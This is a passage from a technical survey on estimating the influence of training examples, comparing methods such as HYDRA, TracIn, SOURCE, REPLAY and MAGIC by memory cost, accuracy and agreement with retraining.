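Forward accumulation stores a sensitivity vector for each training example, and removing the Hessian doesn't reduce the memory these vectors need. For 50,000 examples and the 61,706 parameters of LeNet-5, they take about 12 GB at four bytes per number. Momentum requires a second vector per example, which brings the total to about 25 GB for a model that takes up a quarter of a megabyte.

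For a language model with 7 billion parameters, a single sensitivity takes 28 GB. Tracking the 2.2 million fine-tuning examples that Li, Le and colleagues scored for OLMo-3-7B would take about 62 petabytes, or 123 petabytes with momentum. Even 100 suspicious examples would need 5.6 terabytes with momentum. AdamW keeps another running average, so a version for AdamW would need a third vector per example. Forward HYDRA is therefore practical for small networks, or for a few examples or groups in a larger one, but not for searching a language model's training set.

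Bae and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues considered following only the last epoch of training for larger models, as Hara and colleagues had, which in both cases loses information about earlier epochs.

With only one validation set, however, removing the Hessian allows a much smaller calculation. The Hessian is the only term in the recurrence that mixes different parameters. Without it, the dot product of δ with a fixed validation gradient follows the same recurrence as δ, with numbers in place of vectors. A developer could train once to get the final validation gradient, then repeat the run with the same starting parameters and batches. At each step of the second run, they would take the dot product of that gradient with each batch example's gradient and update two numbers per example. For 50,000 examples, those numbers take up 0.4 MB instead of 25 GB.

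This method gives the same scores as HYDRA, apart from rounding errors, and takes roughly as much computation as a second training run plus the dot products. That may be practical for fine-tuning, but rarely for training a large model from scratch. The method keeps the memory needed to search for harmful examples manageable, but it doesn't correct the scores for curvature.

### TracIn

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) define an example's influence by how validation loss changed during training. If every batch contains a single example, they attribute the change in validation loss at each step to the example used in that step. An example's ideal TracIn score is the sum of the changes attributed to it. The scores of all the examples add up exactly to the change in validation loss between the start and end of training.

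With larger batches, several examples share each step. Pruthi and colleagues approximate the change in validation loss as linear and give each example the part due to its own gradient. With the sign reversed so that positive scores mean harmful, and with a factor of n to match the scale of an influence score, the formula is:

**−(n/B) · Σₜ ηₜ ∇V(θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)**

The sum covers the steps whose batch contained z. If momentum and weight decay are negligible, HYDRA's fast score is the same sum with the final gradient ∇V(θ_T) in place of ∇V(θₜ). The fast score therefore measures how each parameter change caused by z would affect the final loss if later training left that change intact, whereas TracIn measures only the change's immediate effect.

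The two can give opposite answers. Take the earlier three-step run on the four values, which went from θ = 0 through 2 and 3 to 3.5. The table gives the score of each training value:

| Training value | Exact derivative of the run | HYDRA | TracIn | Gradient dot product at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | +0.5 | −2.75 | −1.5 |
| 3 | +0.6 | +2.0 | −4.0 | −0.5 |
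| 10 | +6.75 | +12.5 | −12.75 | +6.5 |

TracIn ranks the 10 as the most helpful example, although giving it more weight would raise the final validation loss. Validation loss is lowest at θ = 2.5, so at the start of the run, pulling θ up from 0 lowered the loss, and the 10 pulled hardest. By the end, θ had passed 2.5 and the same pull raised the loss. If training continued at the same learning rate, the harm would outweigh the early benefit after seven steps, and the 10's TracIn score would become positive.

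This correctly describes how the validation loss changed, but it doesn't show which examples to delete. Without the 10, the other examples would still have pulled θ up from 0, so most of the early benefit would have happened anyway.

TracIn also depends on the order of the batches. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, two identical examples can get scores that differ by several orders of magnitude if they appear in different batches. A more practical version, TracInCP, uses a few saved checkpoints (copies of the parameters from during training). At each checkpoint k, it scores every training example, whether or not the example was in a recent batch. Up to a constant factor, its score is:

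−Σₖ ηₖ ∇V(θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ)

Identical examples now get identical scores, and the developer needs to store only the chosen checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than the same number of evenly spaced ones, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. On CIFAR-10, different checkpoints also highlighted mislabelled images from different classes, with more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th.

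Pruthi and colleagues checked the linear approximation on an MNIST network with 240,000 parameters. Across individual training steps and 100 test images, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in loss was 0.978. This is good evidence for the approximation within a single step. It doesn't test whether the sum over steps predicts the effect of removing an example, because removing an example also changes the later steps.

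Pruthi and colleagues also tried to find wrong labels on CIFAR-10. They changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class with the highest predicted probability under a model trained on the original labels, and ranked the images by self-influence. The top 20% of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, while the top 20% of the influence-function ranking contained less than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer, where the inverse Hessian could be computed directly, so a poor iterative solver doesn't explain the result. But the experiment didn't use a validation set. Self-influence under TracIn is a weighted sum of squared gradient norms, so the result shows that mislabelled images tend to have large gradients during training.

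Restricting the score to the last layer saves a lot of computation. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one example is the product of two vectors, one from the layer's input and one from its output, so the dot product of two gradients reduces to two much shorter dot products. Using this method and random projection, Pruthi and colleagues scored 1.28 million ImageNet photographs at three checkpoints, with 1,472 numbers per image. But the important differences may be in other layers. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that some deliberate attacks on a training set were visible only in a network's first layer.

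The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. The survey notes that TracIn would have to change considerably to match momentum or Adam, whereas HYDRA already includes momentum.

### The plain gradient dot product

The simplest curvature-free score uses only the final model:

**−∇V(θ_T)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_T)**

This is the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* that it often works as well as or better than methods that approximate the inverse. They also criticise TracIn for adding up scores from different stages of training, because an example's effect can change and the scores can then cancel, as they did for the 10 in the run above.

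In one experiment, they used five versions of three datasets with labeling errors made by human annotators. They removed the 5% of images with the worst scores and retrained. Average test accuracy was 82.27% with the final model's dot product, 80.07% with TracIn, and 80.90% when they removed nothing. This supports their criticism of early checkpoints, at least for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

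Heavy damping makes influence scores almost proportional to plain dot products, so a developer who needs it for stability gains little from computing the Hessian. But experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that lighter damping keeps useful information.

Yang and colleagues also argue that developers mainly need to know whether an example is helpful or harmful, and that the dot product has a reliable sign even when its magnitude is wrong. A training example whose gradient resembles the validation gradient should help on validation data, whatever the shape of the loss. This is true of one small training step, but the sign can be wrong for retraining, as it was in the two-parameter example, and the sign is what matters most when deciding which examples to delete.

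Their tests on artificial data show when the simplification is reasonable. On two well-separated clusters of points, with 10 wrong labels among 150, the dot product agreed almost perfectly with the influence score from logistic regression. The curvature probably didn't differ enough between directions to matter, because both features had similar scales. On two interlocking half-moons, with 20 wrong labels among 200, the dot products from a small neural network separated the mislabelled points from the rest, but its influence scores did not. Yang and colleagues suspect that errors in the inverse Hessian caused this. However, wrong labels are only a proxy for harm. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' FashionMNIST experiment, an accurate Hessian changed the ranking almost completely.

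The time saved by avoiding the Hessian depends on the setting. On the image datasets, Yang and colleagues' method ran over 100 times faster than LiSSA, EK-FAC and DataInf, and over 800 times faster than EK-FAC on one dataset. For a large language model such as OLMo-3-7B, leaving out the curvature would have saved almost nothing, because computing the training gradients took nearly all of LoGRA's preparation time, while using six checkpoints would have required about six times as many gradients.

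*Data Shapley in One Training Run* avoids storing a separate gradient for each example by computing the gradient dot products during training. If the GPU has enough memory, this is about as fast as ordinary training. The validation examples must be available before training starts. Pruthi and colleagues considered this impractical for explaining arbitrary predictions, but a developer with a fixed validation set already meets the requirement.

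The dot product can also be misleading if the model has barely trained. Yang and colleagues warn that gradients at this stage are noisy and are a poor guide to where training is heading. Late in training, the dot product can understate an example's influence because the model may fit the example so well that it has almost no gradient left. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* gives this as a reason to follow the whole run, since earlier checkpoints may still reveal the example's effect.

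### Is removal the right yardstick?

Pruthi and colleagues defend TracIn partly by questioning whether a score should predict the effect of removing an example. If a training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one may have almost no effect, even though the two together matter a great deal. TracIn can credit both copies for their effects during training.

Duplicates are a problem for leave-one-out retraining, but when cleaning data it is natural to score and delete the copies as a group. The developer still needs to know how the deletion will affect validation loss, which even an accurate history of how the loss fell doesn't show.

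How much approximation is acceptable therefore depends on how the score will be used. If a person will inspect every flagged example, a ranking based on gradients can save work even when some signs are wrong, because the inspector can keep useful examples that automatic deletion would remove. Large gradients add to the risk because they can make a training example look influential for many unrelated test examples. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples, which had large gradients, from some of their lists for this reason.

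### Keeping some of the curvature

SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues, is a compromise between computing the exact recurrence and ignoring the Hessian. It divides a training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessians as statistically constant within each one. The recurrence for a segment then has a closed form, much like the one for training that continues from an optimum. SOURCE approximates the Hessian with EK-FAC.

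In their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints instead of the parameters from every step. SOURCE can still account for the learning-rate schedule and for an example's position in training. Unlike HYDRA and TracIn, it also accounts for later training undoing part of an example's effect. Its accuracy depends on how much the curvature changes within a segment. A developer can use more segments to follow those changes, but each one needs its own curvature estimate and another set of training gradients.

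## Exact derivatives through a whole training run

Reverse accumulation gives the exact hypergradient, but it requires the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. Engstrom and colleagues found a way to provide these parameters for large models without storing all of them. They also found that the exact hypergradient of an ordinary training run is often infinite or useless, so the training recipe may have to change.

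### Why automatic differentiation runs out of memory

Deep learning software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which breaks a calculation into elementary operations with known derivatives. A forward pass carries out the operations and stores their intermediate results, then a backward pass uses these results to combine the derivatives by the chain rule. This takes only a few times as long as the calculation itself, but the memory required grows with the number of operations.

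A training run is also a sequence of differentiable operations, so the same software could in principle differentiate the final validation loss with respect to the example weights. But it would have to keep the intermediate results of every step until the run ended. If one step produces 5 gigabytes of them, 10,000 steps produce 50 terabytes. According to Engstrom and colleagues, even a toy model trained on MNIST would need terabytes.

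Step-wise differentiation avoids most of this storage. Write sₜ for the optimiser state at step t, which is the parameters plus anything else the optimiser carries forward, such as AdamW's running averages. Each training step computes sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w), where w is the vector of example weights and hₜ is the update for that step's batch. Given sₜ, the software can repeat step t, recreate its intermediate results and differentiate through that step alone:

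1. Train the model and store every state from s₀ to s_T.
2. Set u to the gradient of validation loss with respect to the final state.
3. For each step from the last to the first, load sₜ and form the single number uᵀhₜ(sₜ, w).
4. Differentiate this number with respect to w and add the result to the examples' scores.
5. Differentiate it with respect to sₜ. The result is the new u for the step before.

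For plain gradient descent, this is the reverse accumulation described earlier. For any other optimiser, the software computes the derivatives, so no one has to derive a formula by hand, as Deng and colleagues did for AdamW. The remaining problem is storing the states. With AdamW, each state is three times the size of the model, or 1.5 GB for GPT-2 small, so a run of 10,000 steps needs 15 terabytes instead of the 5 estimated earlier.

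### REPLAY

REPLAY stores a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. This works only if training is deterministic, because a repeated step has to produce exactly the same state as the first time. The developer has to fix the order of the data, any random changes to the images, and every other source of randomness.

The algorithm splits the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then repeats the training in the last segment, splitting it into k shorter segments in the same way. It continues until a segment is only k steps long. It then has every state in that segment and can differentiate backwards through them. Afterwards, it deletes those states and moves to the previous segment.

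For a run of 1,000 steps with k = 10, this goes as follows:

1. Train for 1,000 steps, saving the states at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. Train again from step 900, saving the states at 900, 910, 920 and so on up to 990.
3. Train again from step 990, saving every state up to 999.
4. Differentiate backwards from step 999 to step 990, then delete those ten states.
5. Train again from step 980 to recover the states up to 989, differentiate through them, and continue in this way back to step 900.
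6. Delete the states saved in step 2 and start on the segment from 800 to 899.

At any time, the algorithm holds at most ten states at each of three levels, or 30 in total. Each level repeats the whole run about once. Engstrom and colleagues give the general cost as memory for about k log_k(T) states and 1 + log_k(T) training runs, which makes four runs here, including the original one. (A developer who saves the first ten states during the original run avoids one of the four.)

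The choice of k trades memory for time. These are the costs for 1,000 steps of GPT-2 small with AdamW:

| k | States in memory | Memory | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 30 GB | 11 |
| 10 | 30 | 45 GB | 4 |
| 32 | 64 | 95 GB | 3 |
| 1,000 (store everything) | 1,000 | 1.5 TB | 2 |

Longer runs add little. At 10,000 steps with k = 10, the algorithm needs 40 states and five runs.

These figures leave out the differentiation itself. Each training step already contains a backward pass, and REPLAY has to differentiate through that pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic, and the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training doesn't yet support this operation. Maclaurin and colleagues' method, which runs training in reverse, needs even less storage, but it is sensitive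 to rounding errors and doesn't work for gradient descent without momentum.

### Metasmoothness

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, many of the hypergradients were plus or minus infinity. This can happen because, in the recurrence for plain gradient descent, each backward step multiplies u by I − ηH, which lengthens u in directions where the training loss curves downwards. If u grows by 0.5% per step, it exceeds the largest 32-bit number after about 18,000 steps. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) measured growth at about this rate in a language model with 86 million parameters, where the scores overflowed over the full run but not over short stretches of it.

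A finite derivative can be useless too. Suppose that changing one example's weight by a fraction x of its normal value changes validation loss by 0.1x − 0.001 sin(1000x). The sine term never moves the loss by more than 0.001, yet it makes the exact derivative at x = 0 equal to 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. Extrapolating from that derivative predicts that removing the example (x = −1) will raise the loss by 0.9, but the loss actually falls by about 0.1. The derivative is correct, but it only gives a good estimate for weight changes much smaller than 0.001, far less than removing the example.

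A training routine is metasmooth if its hypergradient changes slowly as the example weights, or other hyperparameters, change. Engstrom and colleagues estimate metasmoothness without computing any hypergradients. They choose a random direction in which to change the hyperparameters, then train once with no change, once with a small change h, and once with a change of 2h. For each model parameter, they check whether it moved in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. Agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1. The measure is the average of these values, weighted by how far each parameter moved between the first run and the third, so it lies between −1 and 1.

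For example, if one parameter ends the three runs at 0, 1 and 2 and another at 0, 1 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and 0.5, and the measure is (2 − 0.5)/2.5 = 0.6. A parameter that went from 0 to 1 and back to 0 would have no weight, so the measure can make a routine look smoother than it is. The measure also tests only one direction. But in experiments with ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, it was a good predictor of how much Engstrom and colleagues could change validation loss by following the hypergradient.

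In the same experiments, several changes to the recipe made training smoother:

- widening the network;
- putting batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, before each activation function instead of after it;
- scaling down the network's final output.

Batch size also mattered. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. A later experiment also used averaging in place of max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

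Adam and AdamW need a further change because they divide each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Adding a small constant inside the root limits the slope. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the slope can't exceed 500. Adam's usual constant doesn't limit it because that constant is added outside the root. The constant inside the root needs tuning, since Engstrom and colleagues found that training was less smooth when it was too large, or when the peak learning rate was much too high or too low.

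After these changes, the scores describe the modified recipe, but a developer may want to keep using the original. One experiment suggests that much of the information carries over. Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using hypergradients to raise validation loss. Training on the altered images cut test accuracy from 92% to 78% with the smooth recipe, and from 92.8% to 82.6% with a standard one. But the experiment tested the combined effect of deliberately damaging images, so it doesn't guarantee that a ranking of ordinary examples would also hold for the standard recipe.

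### MAGIC

*MAGIC*, by Ilyas and Engstrom, applies REPLAY to example weights. It computes the derivative of a loss with respect to every example's weight through the actual training run. The weights are normally 1 instead of 1/n, so each derivative equals the influence score divided by n, and the predicted effect of removing an example is the negative of its derivative. To predict the effect of removing a group, MAGIC adds up the predictions for the examples in it.

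The scores apply to one seed and one order of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom regard this as a different problem from the usual one, in which training is random. No method can predict the exact loss after random retraining, because part of the difference between two runs comes from the seed. If the developer fixes the seed, only the data can change the result, so perfect prediction is possible in principle.

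The MAGIC experiments used three models: ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia, and Gemma-2B fine-tuned with LoRA on about 270,000 instructions and answers. Each experiment removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the predicted and actual losses on individual test examples. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Two earlier methods, EK-FAC and TRAK (which treats the network as linear around its final parameters), reached only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the other two gave numbers of the wrong order of magnitude.

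Some of this gap comes from the test, because EK-FAC and TRAK estimate the average effect over many training runs and don't account for the particular batches in this one. Anyone who deletes examples and retrains with a new seed also needs that average. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would provide it, but each seed requires another training run and another hypergradient. Even so, an LDS of 0.96 is strong evidence that the linear approximation works well for small random removals from a smooth training run.

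The approximation gets worse as removals get larger, but how quickly depends on the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom saw the LDS fall when they removed up to 20% of the data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, the LDS of the exact scores fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the images instead of 1%. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both removal sizes.

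For each validation target, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model. On CIFAR-10, that was about 15 minutes on one A100 processor, so separate scores for 500 test images would take 125 hours. As with any reverse accumulation, a single run is enough if a developer needs only the average loss over those images. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to imitation learning, in which a model learns to act from demonstrations. It scores each demonstration by its effect on a single measure of performance and uses the scores to guide further data collection.

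If training isn't smooth from the start, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the initial model. This was enough to make training smooth, but the scores then don't include the effects of examples during those early steps.

### SOURCE

SOURCE, the compromise from the previous section, doesn't repeat any training. Bae and colleagues start from the same recurrence as unrolling but average it over the random choice of batches, so SOURCE doesn't need a record of which examples were in which batch, and the training run doesn't have to be repeatable.

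Within each segment of K steps, they replace the changing learning rate, Hessian and example gradient with their averages η, H and g, and treat the random variation at different steps as independent. Two quantities then describe the segment:

**S = exp(−ηKH)**

**r = (I − S) H⁻¹ g**

The matrix S gives the fraction of an earlier parameter change that survives the segment. Along a direction with curvature c, this fraction is e raised to the power −ηKc. The vector r is the effect of the example's own gradients during the segment, after allowing for how much later steps in the segment undo. With three segments, the sensitivity of the final parameters to extra weight on the example is:

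**−(r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁)**

Multiplying this by the validation gradient gives the influence score. With one segment, the formula is close to an ordinary damped influence function, except that the gradient and Hessian are averages over the run.

The earlier two-parameter case shows why it matters when a training example appears. The curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the validation gradient is (1, 0.1) and the example's gradient is (1, −0.2). Suppose these values stay constant and training has two segments of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. If the example appears only in the second segment, its score is −0.81, so it is helpful. If it appears only in the first, the second segment removes its effect on the first parameter but keeps 90% of its effect on the second. Its score is then +0.17, so it is harmful. An influence function computed from the final model gives the example the same score in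 both cases.

Bae and colleagues used three segments with two checkpoints each. EK-FAC makes S easy to calculate because it already provides the curvature along each direction. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. Averaging the parameters within each segment first reduces this to three times as much.

Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with EK-FAC influence functions, TracIn and TRAK on models ranging from a small MNIST network to GPT-2. They retrained on random subsets with several seeds and averaged the results, so their LDS figures aren't comparable with MAGIC's. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when the scores came from one training run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when they were averaged over ten. Its advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. In one test they stopped training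 after three epochs on data with many wrong labels or values, and in another they trained on one dataset and then a second. There, SOURCE with one training run usually did better than the other methods with ten. They also tested HYDRA on FashionMNIST, and concluded that an accurate Hessian matters for good predictions.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to SOURCE. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for scoring training data, ran SOURCE with eight checkpoints and scored 64 queries. SOURCE took five times as long as EK-FAC in one setting and six times as long in a much larger one. It was more accurate in the smaller setting (0.77 against 0.68) but less accurate in the larger one (0.28 against 0.43). However, its segments were only four steps long, so these results are weak evidence about the long runs Bae and colleagues designed it for. The library's own version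 of EK-FAC took about a tenth as long as the one in this comparison, with similar accuracy. SOURCE fits EK-FAC at each checkpoint, so the same engineering could probably make it faster too.

### Sharing the cost between many targets

Getting separate scores for many validation examples still takes many runs of REPLAY. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduce the number by running it on combinations of validation examples. With 100 runs for 500 examples, their best LDS was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the children's stories, about half of what 500 runs achieve. They developed two methods because the best combinations depend on the aim. MAGE minimizes the overall error in the table of scores, so it concentrates on the validation examples with the largest scores. SPELL gives every validation example equal importance. On CIFAR-10 with 100 runs, MAGE had the lower error, 16% against 78%, but SPELL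 had the higher LDS, 0.45 against 0.34, so a method can have a low overall error and still produce poor rankings for most of the validation set.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) uses forward accumulation, so the validation target doesn't have to be known in advance. The method makes a random change to all the example weights at once and tracks how the parameters respond during training. After doing this for k random changes, it can estimate the effect of deleting any small group of examples on any later measurement. It also tracks higher derivatives, so its estimate for a group can differ from the sum of the members' scores, which matters for near-duplicates. Keeping the error below ε takes preparation time and storage roughly proportional to 1/ε². This guarantee assumes that the higher derivatives shrink fast enough, which Gunn has checked only in small experiments with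 a minimal language model.

Gunn's method suits questions about a known group, such as one artist's work, better than a search for harmful examples. In a simple first-order version, each direction randomly raises or lowers each example's weight by a fixed amount, and the estimate for one example includes noise from all the others. With k directions and n examples whose scores are of similar size, the noise is about √(n/k) times a typical score. For 50,000 examples and 100 directions, that is about 22 times a typical score, whereas one run of REPLAY gives all 50,000 scores exactly.

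## How well the scores predict retraining

Every method described so far predicts how validation loss would change if a training example were given less weight or removed. To check these predictions, researchers remove examples, retrain the model and measure the loss. There are several versions of this test, and the same scores can pass one and fail another.

### What each test measures

| Test | What researchers remove | Randomness in training | Question it answers |
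|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | One example at a time | New or fixed | How does each example affect a retrained model? |
| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out | One example, from one step or every step | Same starting parameters and batches | How did the example affect this particular run? |
| LDS | Random subsets | New or fixed | Do the summed scores rank subsets correctly? |
| Group removal | A group chosen in advance | Usually several seeds | What would this particular deletion do? |

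Noise from random seeds affects leave-one-out tests most, because a single example has so little effect. If this noise is three times as large as the typical difference between examples' effects, even perfect scores would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the measured effects. Averaging nine retraining runs per example would raise this to 0.71, and reaching 0.95 would take more than 80 runs. A low correlation can therefore result from noisy measurements as well as from inaccurate scores.

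Fixing the seed and data order removes this noise, but the result then applies only to that seed and order. A developer who cleans a dataset will usually retrain with different batches, if only because deleting examples changes how the rest are grouped.

Removing larger subsets also helps, since the combined effect of 100 random examples varies about ten times as much as the effect of one. But a high LDS doesn't guarantee accurate predictions when a developer deletes examples from one end of the ranking, because the random subsets used to compute it mix helpful and harmful examples.

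### Early success and fragility

The first results for modern models were encouraging. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, Koh and Liang closely predicted the effect of removing each of the 500 most influential images. For their convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, even though training hadn't converged.

But that test was fairly easy. It covered the 100 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified test image, so the effects were large compared with the noise. Koh and Liang also continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch, which probably kept the network near the same minimum.

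Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tried more architectures in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and found much less agreement between the scores and retraining. Their simplest experiments used networks small enough for an exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers. With weight decay, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably.

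Basu and colleagues computed the Hessian exactly, so an inaccurate solver can't explain these failures. Switching to a sampled approximation made the correlations only slightly worse. They also started retraining from the trained parameters, as Koh and Liang had. They suspect curvature is partly responsible, because as they added layers, curvature rose and the linear approximation became less accurate.

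The exact figures are uncertain because each correlation came from one test flower and the most influential sixth of the training flowers (at most 25). On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found that even the leave-one-out measurements were noisy. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments and metrics behind these results and wrote that the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

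### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues offered an explanation. They split the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from a random start may reach a different minimum from retraining that continues from the current parameters.
- **Proximity gap:** damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
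- **Non-convergence gap:** if the original training stopped early, retraining to the end also includes the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation error:** the formula extrapolates from an infinitesimal change in weight.
- **Solver error:** the inverse-Hessian-vector product is approximate.

Across tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the three gaps accounted for most of the difference between the scores and the results of retraining. For most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that the scores were fairly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining.

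The four-value example shows the non-convergence gap. Suppose training stops at θ = 3.5, short of the optimum at 4. Removing the value 3 and retraining to the new optimum gives θ = 4.33, a rise of 0.83. But finishing the training without removing anything would have produced 0.5 of that rise.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) leaves out this effect. Write θₛ for the current parameters, whether or not training has converged. The PBRF gives the parameters that minimise:

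**(1/n) · [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] + ε · L(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θₛ‖²**

Each Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its current output. If ℓ(u) is the loss for output u with the label held fixed, and v is the current output, then for a single output:

D = ℓ(u) − ℓ(v) − ℓ′(v) · (u − v)

This is the Bregman divergence. For squared error it equals ½(u − v)², which depends only on the change in output, not on the label. The PBRF therefore describes a model that adjusts to a new weight on z under a penalty for changing its other predictions or its parameters.

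When ε = 0, the minimum is exactly θₛ, because any change in outputs or parameters would add a penalty. The curvature there is the Gauss–Newton matrix plus λ, which is always invertible. The usual damped influence formula therefore gives the exact first derivative, even for a network that hasn't converged. In the four-value example with no damping, removing the 3 under the PBRF moves θ from 3.5 to 3.67, and the influence formula predicts 3.63.

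Later work has adopted this target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to justify influence estimates for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the poor results of the original influence functions motivated such reformulations.

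The PBRF is a well-defined quantity for comparing solvers, and Bae and colleagues argue that it can still identify influential or mislabelled examples. But all three gaps separate it from the result of deleting an example and training a new model, so an accurate estimate of the PBRF is only weak evidence about what that deletion will do.

### How small changes grow during training

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa et al., 2023) examines five assumptions behind influence functions and shows how to address four of them. For instance, the loss doesn't have to be convex. If the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and the formula correctly predicts its location, but retraining isn't guaranteed to reach it.

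The assumption they couldn't repair is that a small change in weight produces a proportionally small change in the final parameters. Consider two runs with the same batches, one of which gives some examples extra weight ε. If S is the sum of the learning rates so far, the distance between their parameters is at most:

Cε · S · (1 + e^(2AS))

The constant C limits how much the extra weight can change the gradients, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradients can vary. With A = 1, raising S from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 13,000 times as large.

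In real runs, the distance can be much smaller than such a bound, so Schioppa and colleagues measured it. They used BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of text, and a ResNet to classify CIFAR-10 images. Starting from a partly trained model, they gave 16 training examples extra weight. The distance did grow exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

They also tested how long the scores remained useful. They computed scores at one checkpoint, reduced the weight of one training example and continued training. Across 32 training and 16 test examples, the scores for BERT were good predictors of the changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and also declined.

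Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited amount of further training, which seems too pessimistic as a general rule. They computed their scores from a single checkpoint without accounting for later steps, whereas MAGIC accounts for the whole run and reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 with a smooth training recipe. Their conclusion still applies to most developers, who use ordinary recipes and scores from a final checkpoint.

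The same experiments suggest that the scores can help correct wrong predictions without retraining. For each wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them with the correct answer for the test example, and fine-tuned for up to 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected many more mistakes than relabelling random examples from the same class. With the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2%. The experiment shows that the scores can be used to find examples that can change a prediction, but most of the original labels were correct, so it doesn't test whether the scores can be used to find labelling errors.

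### Matching the optimiser

Deng and colleagues looked for the sources of error in scores that follow the training run. They compared the scores with trajectory-specific leave-one-out retraining, and divide the errors into three levels:

- **Configuration:** the formula assumes a different optimiser, batch order or learning-rate schedule from the one in the actual run.
- **Algorithm:** the formula uses approximations, mainly the linear one at each step.
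- **System:** rounding and other hardware effects make even repeated training runs differ slightly.

The largest configuration error came from applying the SGD formula to models trained with AdamW. With AdamW, removing an example changes both the gradient and the running averages that scale each step, so the step no longer changes in proportion to the gradient. The AdamW version described earlier, which Deng and colleagues call AdamW-influence, accounts for this. It takes about three times as much computation and working memory as the SGD version.

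In the earlier comparison, matching the formula to the optimiser raised the rank correlation for GPT-2 from 0.480 to 0.842 at a learning rate of 0.00001. The reverse experiment confirms that the match matters. When Deng and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.71 and the AdamW formula had only 0.05.

The remaining error depends on the learning rate and on how much training follows the removed example. These are the correlations for GPT-2 on sequences of 256 tokens. Doubling the number of sequences doubled the length of the run from 48 steps to 96:

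| Learning rate | SGD formula, 48 steps | AdamW formula, 48 steps | SGD formula, 96 steps | AdamW formula, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.00005 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.00001 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

The longer run halved the correlation at the highest rate but made little difference at the lowest. Both runs are very short, and each correlation covers only 50 training examples, so the table doesn't show how well the method would work over thousands of steps.

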